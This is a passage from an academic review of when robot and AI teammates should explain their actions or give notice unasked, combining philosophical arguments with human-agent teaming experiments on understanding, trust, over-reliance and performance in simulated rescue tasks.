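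They support this demand by predicting that people will insist on it. It becomes a moral argument if one adds the premise that someone who uses discretion on another person's behalf should be ready to account for how she used it. An estate agent who sells a house for less than the asking price should be able to tell the owner why, even if the price was good. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) similarly lists an obligation to justify one's behaviour with good reasons as one of three aspects of responsibility.

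This premise covers the robot's own choices as well as those the handler approves, so it fits the robot's turn into the side room better than the other two premises do. But it supports giving an account only when the handler asks for one, and that account could often wait until the debriefing.

Delegation also calls for justification, which requires more than Lewis's kind of explanation. If the robot says "I turned because I detected heat", it gives part of the causal history. To justify the turn, it would have to add that possible casualties take priority over the route, and this would have to be both its actual reason and a good one.

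Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) have built robots that justify refusing an instruction, which they describe in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*. The robot checks whether the speaker is authorised to give the instruction, and whether it can and should carry the instruction out. If not, it declines and says why. They demonstrate this in four dialogues with fully autonomous robots. A refusal is a good example of when to give a reason unasked, because a person told only "no" doesn't know whether to rephrase the instruction, find someone with more authority or give up.

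### What partners tell each other without being asked

These premises mostly concern accounts that people can ask for. Theories of acting together bear more directly on who has to speak first.

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules but aren't doing anything together. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, explain why a convoy takes more than each driver intending to do her part and everybody knowing this. Suppose Alice is leading Bob home from the party only until he knows the way, and she privately comes to believe that he now does. As far as she can tell, they have achieved the goal, so she has no reason to keep pursuing it and may drive off, leaving Bob lost if she is wrong.

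A stricter definition could hold both drivers to the goal until they both know that the trip is over. But then Alice would have to keep pursuing a goal that she believes is already achieved, or that she has found to be impossible. Cohen and Levesque's solution lets her drop the goal, but not silently. In the version that the computer scientist Peter Stone presents in lecture slides, p is the team's goal and q is what the goal depends on. Each member's attitude takes one of four forms:

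- She still wants p.
- She believes that p is achieved, and aims to let the team know.
- She believes that p is impossible, and aims to let the team know.
- She believes that p is now irrelevant because q no longer holds, and aims to let the team know.

Suppose the robot is carrying a medical kit to the stairwell because a medic there needs it. If it delivers the kit, or finds that the stairwell has collapsed or the medic has left, it should tell its teammates without waiting for a question they often wouldn't think to ask.

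In the formal theory, letting the team know means establishing mutual belief, in which everyone believes something, believes that everyone else believes it, and so on. Taken literally, this could require endless confirmations over a poor radio link. Friedenberg and Halpern show in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that people can act jointly without common belief in this standard sense, so a robot in a collapsed building probably doesn't need to establish it in full.

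Someone who drops out silently isn't jointly committed by the theory's definition, but it doesn't follow that she has wronged anybody. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks obligations are part of acting together, so if two people are out for a walk together and one marches off ahead, the other is entitled to complain. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, thinks people can cooperate without any such obligation.

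The argument can avoid this dispute by using a more modest premise, that someone who invites others to rely on her should warn them when doing so stops being safe. A manufacturer that sells a robot as a teammate has invited handlers to rely on the robot, and so has the fire service that assigns it to them.

Bratman's theory covers more kinds of information. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), he requires partners to respond to each other's intentions and actions, to be committed to the joint activity, and to be prepared to support each other's part in it. Two singers who perform a duet but wouldn't help each other through a mistake are not fully cooperating. Partners' plans also have to fit together. If two people want to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it all red and the other all blue, they need to agree on the color first.

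The handler can respond to the robot's intentions only if she knows them, so Bratman's theory supports telling her about a change of plan even when the goal stays the same. Cohen and Levesque's theory supports this only if the team had committed itself to the route as well as the destination. Bratman also requires teammates to support each other, which gives the robot a reason to report obstacles. A firefighter can help the robot through a closed door only if he knows it is stuck there.

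But Bratman doesn't require partners to tell each other their reasons, or even to have the same ones. One painter may want a prettier house and the other to stop the damp, and they can paint it together without discussing this. Reasons become important when two plans don't fit together and somebody has to change theirs.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed several maxims that people follow in cooperative conversation. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. He compares this with mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects her helper to hand her four, not two or six. Scheutz and colleagues conclude that a robot can be fully transparent without disclosing all its inner workings. A message that covered everything would break the maxim and might leave the listener with a less accurate picture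 of the robot.

The maxim applies to conversations that have already started, so it doesn't determine when a robot should start one. But it helps explain why silence can mislead. If the robot has always reported blocked doors, the handler will take its silence to mean that the doors ahead are open. If the robot then stops reporting blocked doors, it is in effect misinforming her.

### Notice first, reasons on request

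These theories support telling partners, unasked, that a goal has changed status, that a plan has changed, or that something is in the way. They give much weaker support for explaining how the robot compared its routes or weighed its battery against the time. Sometimes the robot does have to give a reason with the news. If a medic came down the stairs five minutes ago, the handler may not believe that the stairwell has collapsed. To make the collapse known to her, the robot has to add that it has just scanned the stairs.

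This weakens the philosophical argument as the opening section reconstructed it. One premise was that if the handler can't know there is anything to ask about, the robot can meet her claim only by giving its reasons unasked. But a short notice is usually enough. Once the robot reports that it has left the route, she knows there is something to ask about and can ask for the reasons when she wants them.

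The premise still holds in some situations. The robot may be about to lose radio contact, so she won't get a chance to ask. She may need the reason immediately to decide what to do, as with a refused instruction. Or she may wrongly think she already knows the reason, as at the glass-walled office.

### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers doubt that people need a system's reasons even when they ask for them. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they were justified because they had good evidence that it relieved pain. He argues that verifying a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it reaches its results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, likewise hold that people can justifiably trust an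 opaque system's results if there are good grounds to consider it reliable, such as careful validation and a record of success.

This objection applies to explanations given on request as well as to those offered unasked. If a search robot had correctly cleared 999 of its last 1,000 rooms, the handler would be justified in relying on it without hearing about its sensors. Its reasons would often add little to her confidence, and asking for them would take time.

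But the robot may have achieved that record in buildings with few glass walls. A reason can show her that today's case differs from those in the record. A program can also be right about most applicants and still reject April for her race, so accuracy doesn't answer Baum and colleagues' question about what Herbert is doing to her. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that reliability alone doesn't justify a doctor in acting on a result.

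The objection hardly affects notices. However reliable the robot is, the medic still needs to know that it will be late with the kit.

### Which decisions, and by whose standard

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to requiring AI systems to be explicable simply because they are AI. In his view, whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision and its effect on people, not on the kind of system that made it. A robot does not need to explain why it steered around a brick, however opaque its software is.

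Defenders of the philosophical argument can accept this, since they also base the claim to reasons on the effects of decisions. It mainly limits proactive disclosure, because it rules out explaining everything merely because a machine did it. It has less effect on explanation on request, because the person who asks has usually found something that matters to her. But designers can't always tell in advance which decisions will matter. For example, driving away from an office is normally routine, but it mattered in this case because there was a man on the floor.

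The "catch" in Robbins's title is more troubling. He argues that if people know which reasons would be acceptable for a decision, they could write these into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. If they don't know, they can't use an explanation to check the decision. Robbins seems to overlook how much easier it is to recognise a bad reason than to list all the good ones. Herbert couldn't write a complete set of rules for hiring managers, but he can see that a postcode shouldn't decide the matter.

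Another objection is that people don't meet the standard that critics set for machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that human decisions are also opaque in many ways. When a firefighter explains why she entered a room, she mentions what she believed and wanted, and nobody asks her to describe her neurons. They argue that similar explanations should usually be enough for machines. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly object that supporters of a right to explanation demand, without good reason, more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

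This is a good objection to requiring the robot to disclose the inner workings of its neural network, whether on request or unasked. But it supports asking the robot for the kind of reasons a human teammate would give. It also supports requiring the robot to give notice unasked, because a firefighter who left the agreed route without telling anyone would have to answer for it too.

There may be reason to hold machines to a somewhat higher standard than people. Vredenburgh's right applies to human bureaucracies as well, but she thinks requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict, partly because explanations of algorithms can be easy to produce. Scheutz and colleagues add that people hide their mistakes to avoid embarrassment, a problem robots don't have. Both points depend on the explanation being faithful, since a false one doesn't help the handler.

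### Explanations for designers, predictability for users

Military teams are a hard case for the philosophical argument, because mistakes can kill people and operators have little time. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability there is mainly useful to the engineers who design systems and investigate their failures. A soldier needs to know when a weapon will and won't work. Training can teach her this without making her an engineer, and being able to predict the weapon reliably may be enough for her to use it responsibly.

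Wood considers it more important to integrate people and machines into well-practised teams, and compares this with how soldiers work with animals. Dog handling partly supports him. A search dog that barks at a pile of rubble gives no reasons, yet its handler can still send for a digging crew. But the dog does alert her, and she has learned when its alerts are unreliable, for example in a strong wind. The comparison is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring reasons, whether or not anyone asks for them, than against requiring notices.

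It also assumes that the team has practised enough with the current version of the machine's software. Wood grants that reasons might help users learn more quickly when a system works. Even if he is right about operators, an investigator who wants to know why a robot left a man behind is among the people he thinks explanations help.

He also worries that if a system can explain itself, operators may assume that they can use it with less risk of mistakes, and may then put less effort into training and teamwork. A commander could treat explainability as a box to tick before deployment. The worry applies to explanations on request as much as to unprompted ones, since people may be reassured just by knowing that the robot can answer questions. Philosophical argument can't settle it, because it is about how people react. But it would be a poor reason to withhold the message about the heat camera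 and the glass, because that message should make the handler less confident that the office is empty.

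## Team experiments: understanding, trust and performance

Most steps of the psychological and sociotechnical arguments are claims about how people behave, as is Wood's worry that people relax once they know a robot can explain itself. Researchers can test such claims by giving explanations to only some people, then comparing the two groups' understanding of the machine, trust in it, or performance with it. Explanations that improve one of these quite often leave the others unchanged.

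### Fetching coloured blocks with a software agent

In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) paired a person with a software agent in a simulated building. The pair had to collect six coloured blocks from its rooms and deliver them in a set order as fast as possible. Each could see only the blocks in the room they were in, and neither could see the other. If both searched the same room or both fetched, say, the red block, the team lost time.

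Sixteen people did the task twice, once with explanations and once without. In both sessions, the agent reported what it saw and did ("Room B2 is empty"). In the session with explanations, it also gave the goal of each action, for example that it was going to Room B3 to search for an orange block.

The teams took 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p=0.95). Yet people said they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it stated its goals (6.1 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale, p=0.030). Fifteen of the 16 participants thought the explaining agent gave the right amount of information, while ten thought the version that didn't explain itself gave too little.

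The improved rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was the only one of seven ratings of understanding and performance that differed significantly. If there were no real effects, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one significant difference among seven independent ratings. Oddly, participants' ratings of how well they understood the agent's reasons hardly changed (5.9 against 5.7, p=0.65), even though a reason was the only thing the longer messages added.

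The result for speed doesn't show that explanations are useless either. Completion times varied a lot, with standard deviations of 118 seconds with explanations and 81 without. If each person's two times are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(118² + 81²) / √16, or about 36 seconds. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 73 seconds faster with explanations to 79 seconds slower. A saving of 30 seconds, or 5%, could matter in a rescue, but the researchers would have needed around 180 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

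Harbers and her colleagues doubted that more participants would have changed the result, because the two averages were so close. They suggested five reasons for it:

- People may have lost as much time reading the explanations as they saved by using them.
- Several people assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, which it did, so they had nothing to correct.
- Luck and mix-ups added noise. Some people confused yellow with light green, for instance.
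- The task may have been so simple that people could work out the agent's reasons from its actions.
- The agent gave only its immediate goals, and its overall strategy might have been more useful.

The comparison is also narrow. The agent gave notice of its actions in both sessions, so the experiment tested only whether reasons help people who already receive notices. A null result fits the conclusion that a notice is usually enough, but an agent that worked silently might have done much worse.

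### Feeling that one understands

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports some of the largest effects, from an online game in which the player had to search eight buildings in a foreign town. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The player then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. A player who entered a dangerous building without the gear died and had to start the town again.

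The analysis covered 140 people, who each played three missions with one of six robots. Half the robots were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they declared some dangerous buildings safe. Each kind of robot came in three versions. One gave only its verdict, one added how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and one added what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up.

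Players who worked with the faulty robot rated their understanding of its decisions at 3.7 out of 7 when it gave only verdicts, 5.5 when it added confidence levels, and 5.7 when it added sensor readings. With the reliable robot, neither addition made a significant difference, perhaps because players who never got hurt had no reason to wonder how it decided.

People who saw only the robot's confidence levels, given as percentages, felt they understood it about as well as those who saw its sensor readings. Wang and colleagues found this concerning. A percentage doesn't show how the robot reached its verdict, so someone who has seen only percentages can't work out that the camera is broken. The researchers didn't test whether either group actually understood the robot.

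*CX-ToM* tested understanding by having people predict the machine's answers, and the rover experiment had them judge its individual actions. Both found gains, but neither had people share the task with the machine.

In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen and her colleagues also tested what people knew about a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants kept track of the robot while watching a virtual environment for threats. Each person used four displays. The simplest showed the robot's state, surroundings and goal. The others added, in turn, the main motive behind its plan, its predictions, and its uncertainty.

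People answered questions about the robot's reasons more accurately when the display included its predictions than when it stopped at its motives. They were also better at saying what it would do next. The differences were fairly small. The choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores, and also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain. So showing a robot's predictions can help people understand its reasons, even though predictions aren't reasons. Perhaps people find it easier to see why the robot is saving its battery once they know how much power it predicts it will use.

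The effects of transparency and explanations on a team also seem to depend on how much the person and the robot rely on each other. Verhagen (2026) concludes this from simulated tasks in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology. In the main experiment, published earlier as *The Influence of Interdependence and a Transparent or Explainable Communication Style on Human-Robot Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), 72 people did two simulated rescue tasks with a virtual robot. In one task the person and the robot could mostly work separately, and in the other they needed each other. The robot stayed silent, reported what it was doing, reported what it was doing and why, or adapted its messages to the situation.

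People trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, with no sign of extra workload. But only the robot that explained itself gave people better situation awareness than the silent one, and only in the task with high interdependence. That fits the sociotechnical argument, which ties the value of explanation to how much team members depend on each other. The degree of interdependence may also help explain Harbers's result, because in the block task a person could have ignored the agent's goals, or even let the agent deliver everything, as some did in their second session.

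### Trust, including trust in empty explanations

Higher trust in a machine is good only if the machine is reliable. In Wang's game, people rated their trust in the faulty robot's ability at 4.3 out of 7 when it gave only verdicts, and at 6.1 or 6.2 when it gave confidence levels or sensor readings. Trust in the robot that was always right ranged from 6.2 to 6.6, so the explanations led people to trust the faulty robot almost as much. This looks like the over-trust that explanations are supposed to prevent.

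Wang and colleagues interpret it differently, arguing that a robot that misses gunmen but reports low confidence when it does so is more useful than one that misses them without warning, and so deserves more trust. Chen and her colleagues argue more generally that revealing uncertainty can build trust in a machine's ability to identify its limits. This is partly convincing, but a rating of overall trust can't separate trust in the robot's warnings from trust in its camera.

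The most recent study of trust, Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), used written scenarios instead of a shared task. Winikoff gave agents with a belief-desire-intention architecture a way to answer contrastive questions. In his example, an agent has fetched its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. Its full answer to why it did this lists six factors, including that a colleague wasn't in her office and that it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. When asked why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, it gives only two factors, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the contrastive answers stayed about the same length however long the full answers became.

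Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. They received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Winikoff analysed 104 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale (p=0.009 for the pancake robot and p=0.042 for the drone). But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who received no explanation.

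In two of the six situations, full explanations made people less likely than those given none to believe that the system had done the right thing. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. A list of reasons may also give people more to disagree with. All the systems had behaved properly, so the loss of confidence was undeserved, but the experiment didn't test how the same explanations would affect trust in a system that had made a mistake.

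When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. The contrastive explanation compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which applied to both methods. People had probably been wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment. Miller's account would predict this weakness in the contrastive explanations, and Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative they have in mind.

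People can also trust a machine more when it gives an explanation with no content. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, somebody asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% if they heard "because I have to make copies". The last reason added no information, since everyone in the queue had to make copies. For 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard that reason or none, and 42% agreed if they heard that the person was in a rush.

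Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. The real and empty explanations produced similar levels of trust. The study is small, and choosing a meal, like copying five pages, has much lower stakes than searching a collapsed building. A handler with a life at stake may read explanations more critically. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a rise in trust as evidence that an explanation informed anyone.

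### Following the machine when it is right

Over-reliance means following a machine when it is wrong. It can increase while the team's score improves, because most machines in these experiments are right most of the time. Suppose the search robot makes 100 reports on whether rooms are empty, and 80 are right and 20 wrong. For each report, the handler either acts on it or does the opposite.

| What accompanies the reports | Right reports she follows | Wrong reports she follows | Correct decisions |
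|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 |
| An empty but persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 77 |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 91 |

The empty explanation adds 12 correct decisions only because it makes her more compliant. It also makes her follow four more wrong reports, any of which could mean leaving somebody behind. If researchers published only the last column, the explanation would look like a success.

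Wang and colleagues published enough data to roughly separate the two effects. When the faulty robot gave only verdicts, people followed 74.2% of its recommendations and made the correct decision 71.9% of the time. When it also gave confidence levels, they followed 84.6% and were correct 91.9% of the time. The robot was wrong in about one decision in six. If that rate was the same in all groups, people given confidence levels followed about 96% of the right recommendations, up from 78%, and about 28% of the wrong ones, down from 57%. Sensor readings worked almost as well. The estimate is approximate because players who died repeated buildings, but it suggests that the information greatly helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, rather than just persuading them to comply.

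In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a group of unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. By design, the plan it ranked first was wrong in three of every eight missions, because the agent lacked outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. At the first level, the agent showed only its basic plan; the second added its reasoning, and the third also added predictions and their uncertainty.

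People performed better as the agent showed them more information. With the full display, they were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Giving reasons ought to help here, as in the example of the drone and the smoke, because the person knows something the agent doesn't.

A later replication also found that the full display helped, but people took longer to decide when they had more to read. Even the replication's simplest display included the agent's reasoning, so the improvement came from adding predictions and uncertainty. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for providing forecasts than for providing explanations. Both experiments used models from Chen's group, which also wrote the review that describes them, so tests by other researchers would be useful.

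The same review reports two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helped people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles and recommended changes of route. In the first, people knew little about the alternative route. When RoboLeader gave a reason ("Dense fog ahead"), they were less likely to follow it uncritically and chose better routes than when it gave only the recommendation. They also reported trusting it less, so judging the explanations by trust alone would have suggested that they failed. The benefit disappeared when RoboLeader also gave the age of its information, which people may have found hard to interpret.

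In the second experiment, people could see information about both routes, and the agent's reasons helped little. The reasons seemed to make things worse for people who had said they tended to rely on automation. A person who can already compare the routes gains less from being told about the fog, and may take the stated reason as a sign that the agent has already reasoned through the choice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI system. People and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, as in the second row of the table.

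Mirsky and colleagues warn that language models make this problem harder, because the models can sound confident and warm whether or not they are competent. The group wants designers to judge success by whether people delegate, check and step in at the right times. Few of the experiments in this section measured this directly.

### Whether the team gets more done

Wang's game also produced the most striking effect on performance. People with the faulty robot completed 52.2% of their missions when it gave only verdicts, 93.7% when it added sensor readings, and 97.1% when it added confidence levels. For the reliable robot the figures were 77.4%, 91.7% and 94.7%, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With only 20 to 30 people in each of these groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. People with the reliable robot failed almost a quarter of their missions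 when it gave only verdicts, even though they could have completed every one by following its advice.

A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), adds an explanation that covered the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. A player who doubted the camera still couldn't tell whether there were gunmen inside. With this explanation and the faulty robot, people completed 43.0% of missions, not significantly different from the 52.2% with no explanation. The microphone made the difference because it could pick up a hostile conversation, revealing gunmen the camera had missed.

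This is evidence that an explanation must give people information that changes what they should do. An accurate account of the robot's sensors may not do that. At the glass-walled office, "my camera detected nobody" would be as unhelpful as the report on the broken camera if the robot didn't mention the glass.

The two papers share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other. The larger analysis also excluded 18 of its 220 participants because they had skipped questions or left the game, and all 18 were in groups that received explanations. If less patient players left when they had more to read, the remaining ones may have been more careful than the players they were compared with. That could account for part of the gap, though surely not all of the rise from 52% to 97%. A more serious limitation is that players received the robot's warnings exactly when they had to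 make a simple choice and had nothing else to do.

For *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) gave people a busier task. In a first experiment, explanations of a machine's decision rules improved situation awareness. In a second, people built a house in Minecraft with a robot partner and received different amounts of information about how the robot decided what to do. Explanations improved novices' performance, although they could also overload them, and worsened experts' performance. The researchers concluded that, for experts, the information wasn't worth the attention it took.

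The same may be true of the handler who has run forty searches. The experiment also shows that a person can understand more without performing better. Experts may still need reasons when a partner behaves unusually, but one that behaves as usual gives them few surprises to explain.

In Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman's experiment, people relied on the robot more when it gave explanations. Higher interdependence lowered trust, reliance and team performance, but it made situation awareness a stronger predictor of how well the team did. If explanations improve awareness in closely coupled teams, they would therefore be more valuable there. However, the link between awareness and performance is a correlation, and teams that perform well may find it easier to keep track of events.

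Verhagen's thesis also describes a system for firefighting robots, similar to the one in the collapsed building. The robot proposes its next destination, explains the proposal and drives there itself, so firefighters don't have to steer it by camera through smoke. He developed the system with expert firefighters and tested it in person and with recorded videos. Comparing it with remote control can't show how much the explanations alone help, because the robot also drives itself, but such a system would be well suited to testing them.

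### Machines that model their teammates

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a person and an agent driven by a language model share a workspace in real time. They varied whether the agent could reason about the person's beliefs and intentions, and who could send messages to whom. This reasoning didn't significantly improve the team's performance, but it did help people understand the agent and feel understood by it.

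When both sides could send messages, teams performed worse, and most participants said that communicating in words added to their burden. Harbers found the same split twelve years earlier with a much simpler agent. The 2024 experiment is the only one described here that used a language model as the teammate, and models have improved greatly since then. A stronger model might choose its messages better, but a person in a fast task would still have to read them.

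The US defence research agency DARPA tested AI advisers rather than AI teammates in its programme Artificial Social Intelligence for Supporting Teams. Six research groups built advisers for teams that searched a damaged building in Minecraft. The advisers followed the players' actions and the markers they placed, and sent short messages meant to improve teamwork. In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted these messages by content. About 30% were encouragement, such as "Great job". About 14% mainly attributed a state of mind or an intention to a player, for example by suggesting that a player seemed to need help with a badly injured victim.

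Teams that received more of these attributions scored lower (r=−0.286) and rescued fewer critical victims (r=−0.242). Williams and colleagues suggest the messages may have interfered with the players' own understanding of each other, or repeated what they already knew. They think a message that identified a teammate's mistake and suggested how to coordinate might be more useful than one that only noted somebody's difficulty.

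These correlations are poor evidence that the messages did harm. Advisers presumably send more messages about people needing help to teams that need help. The share of an adviser's messages that attributed mental states had almost no relation to the score (r=−0.076), as one would expect if struggling teams simply attracted more messages overall. The researchers also first tested for a positive relation, then ran a separate test for a negative one. Because the messages didn't explain the adviser's own behaviour, the results bear on whether machines should tell people their theories about them, but hardly at all on whether machines should give reasons for what they do.

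### Responsibility

Experimenters rarely measure moral responsibility, the main concern of the philosophical argument. One exception is Verhagen's work on simulated firefighting, in which an agent could make morally sensitive decisions itself or leave them to the person. People preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences.

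That supports Baum and colleagues' claim that reasons help a person answer for a decision, although people can feel responsible without being in a position to know what they are doing. In a driving study that Winikoff cites, compared with ordinary answers to "why" questions, contrastive explanations also helped observers assign accountability for collisions and near misses, but didn't improve their understanding. Measuring only the team's speed would have missed both effects.

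### Reviews and meta-analyses

Reviews of transparency are fairly positive. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in safety-critical fields. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload. The effects varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had fitted the information into the main display.

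Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people made better decisions with explained AI advice than on their own, but did no better than people who received the advice without explanations.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. If a robot alone finds 85% of casualties, its handler alone 70% and the two together 80%, the pair does better than the handler but still counts as a loss because it does worse than the robot. On average, the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, although they did better than people working alone. Pairs tended to gain when the human alone was better at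 the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

The transparency experiments probably have better results than the advice experiments partly because their displays include forecasts and uncertainty as well as reasons. In the vehicle task, people also had information that the agent lacked. In many advice experiments, the person has the same text or picture as the machine, so an explanation gives her little to check against what she already knows and may mostly serve to persuade her.

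Most of this pooled evidence concerns a person who receives a recommendation and decides whether to accept it, which is only part of teamwork. It covers the handler who approves the end of a search, but not the medic who has to know when the kit will arrive or the firefighter who opens a door for the robot. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed divided separate subtasks between the person and the AI in advance. In Wang's game and Mercado's vehicle task, people also mostly judged recommendations. The block task, the Minecraft house, the Delft rescue tasks and Zhang's shared workspace are closer to real teamwork, and the effects on results in these studies are smaller, mixed or absent.

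The table takes the pooled findings and the separate experiments together. "Up" means that explanations or transparency tended to increase the outcome.

| Outcome | Direction | Strength of evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People feel they understand the machine | Up, especially if it makes mistakes | Moderate, but the feeling may be wrong | Harbers and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
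| People can answer questions about the machine or predict it | Up | Moderate; forecasts may help as much as reasons | *CX-ToM*; Chen's squad robot; Paleja and colleagues |
| People report trusting it | Often up, sometimes unchanged or down | Moderate, but a poor sign of benefit | Wang and colleagues; Winikoff; RoboLeader; Eiband and colleagues |
| People follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong | Up if the information exposes errors; otherwise over-reliance may grow | Moderate, mostly from judging recommendations | Mercado and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Bansal and colleagues |
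| The team gets better results | Up in some tasks with a fallible machine; otherwise little change, and down for experts in one experiment | Weak for teams with divided tasks | Wang and colleagues; Harbers and colleagues; Paleja and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| People take responsibility for decisions | Up | Weak, with few studies | Verhagen |

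## When to explain: the cost of attention and experiments on timing

The robot's explanations apparently distracted the experts in the Minecraft house experiment, and a handler in a collapsed building has even less attention to spare. If the robot is going to explain anything unasked, its designers have to decide when. One proposal from researchers is to explain just before the robot does something surprising, and another is to do most of the explaining before and after the search.

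### Explaining before the surprise

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) report in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that the software agents they had developed for human-machine teams sometimes did puzzling things, such as suddenly turning away from their destination. The researchers nearly always assumed at first that something had gone wrong, then looked closer and found a good reason, such as a more urgent task. If the people who built an agent make this mistake, its users surely will too.

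Gervasio and colleagues therefore want agents to predict what will surprise their partners and explain it beforehand. In their example, a firefighting drone warns its user that it is about to divert to a fire that is growing faster than expected. The warning keeps her from worrying that the drone is faulty and gives her time to change the plan, for example by sending another drone to the growing fire. If the explanation came afterwards, she might be too late to do so.

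To predict when it will surprise its user, the drone needs some idea of what the user expects. Algorithms for model reconciliation use a detailed model of the person's beliefs, which is hard to get. The 2018 paper instead lists expectations that any sensible teammate would have and proposes that the agent explain itself when it is about to violate one. The messages below are invented for the search robot.

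| Trigger | What the handler expects | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Break with past behaviour | It will act as it did in similar situations | "Turning back because my left motor is overheating." |
| Unusual situation | It will operate normally | "Crossing a flooded room because it's the only way to a casualty." |
| Information she lacks | It knows what she knows | "Avoiding the west corridor because the floor is sagging." |
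| Broken preference | It will respect her instructions | "Entering the area you ruled out because rubble is falling here." |
| Equally good options | It will do the obvious thing | "Searching room 4 before room 3. Either order takes as long." |
| Change of plan | It will follow the plan | "Leaving the route to check a heat source." |
| Indirect route | It will head for its goal | "Going back to the entrance to fetch a medical kit." |

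The robot can check for most of these using its own records, for example by comparing its next action with its logs or the agreed route. One of the researchers' own systems assigns agents to roles in a mission, and there is more reason to explain an assignment the further it is from the best one available.

The evidence that such messages help is thin. In a 2017 study, four people looked at snapshots of a scenario with firefighting and rescue drones, and all four found the unprompted explanations useful. But their only task was to understand what the drones were doing, so reading the messages didn't distract them from other work. They also wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities, which messages about single manoeuvres may not make clear.

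The seven triggers would also have missed the glass-walled office. The handler wasn't surprised when the robot stopped there, because she thought it had found the man. The trigger about missing information covers cases where the robot knows more than she does, and here she knew more than the robot. *Uncommon ground*, a paper on household robots, argues that users probably ask for an explanation because the robot has surprised them. If so, the handler wouldn't have asked for one. Her wrong expectation could delay the medics well before anything surprised her.

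### Moving explanation out of the busy moment

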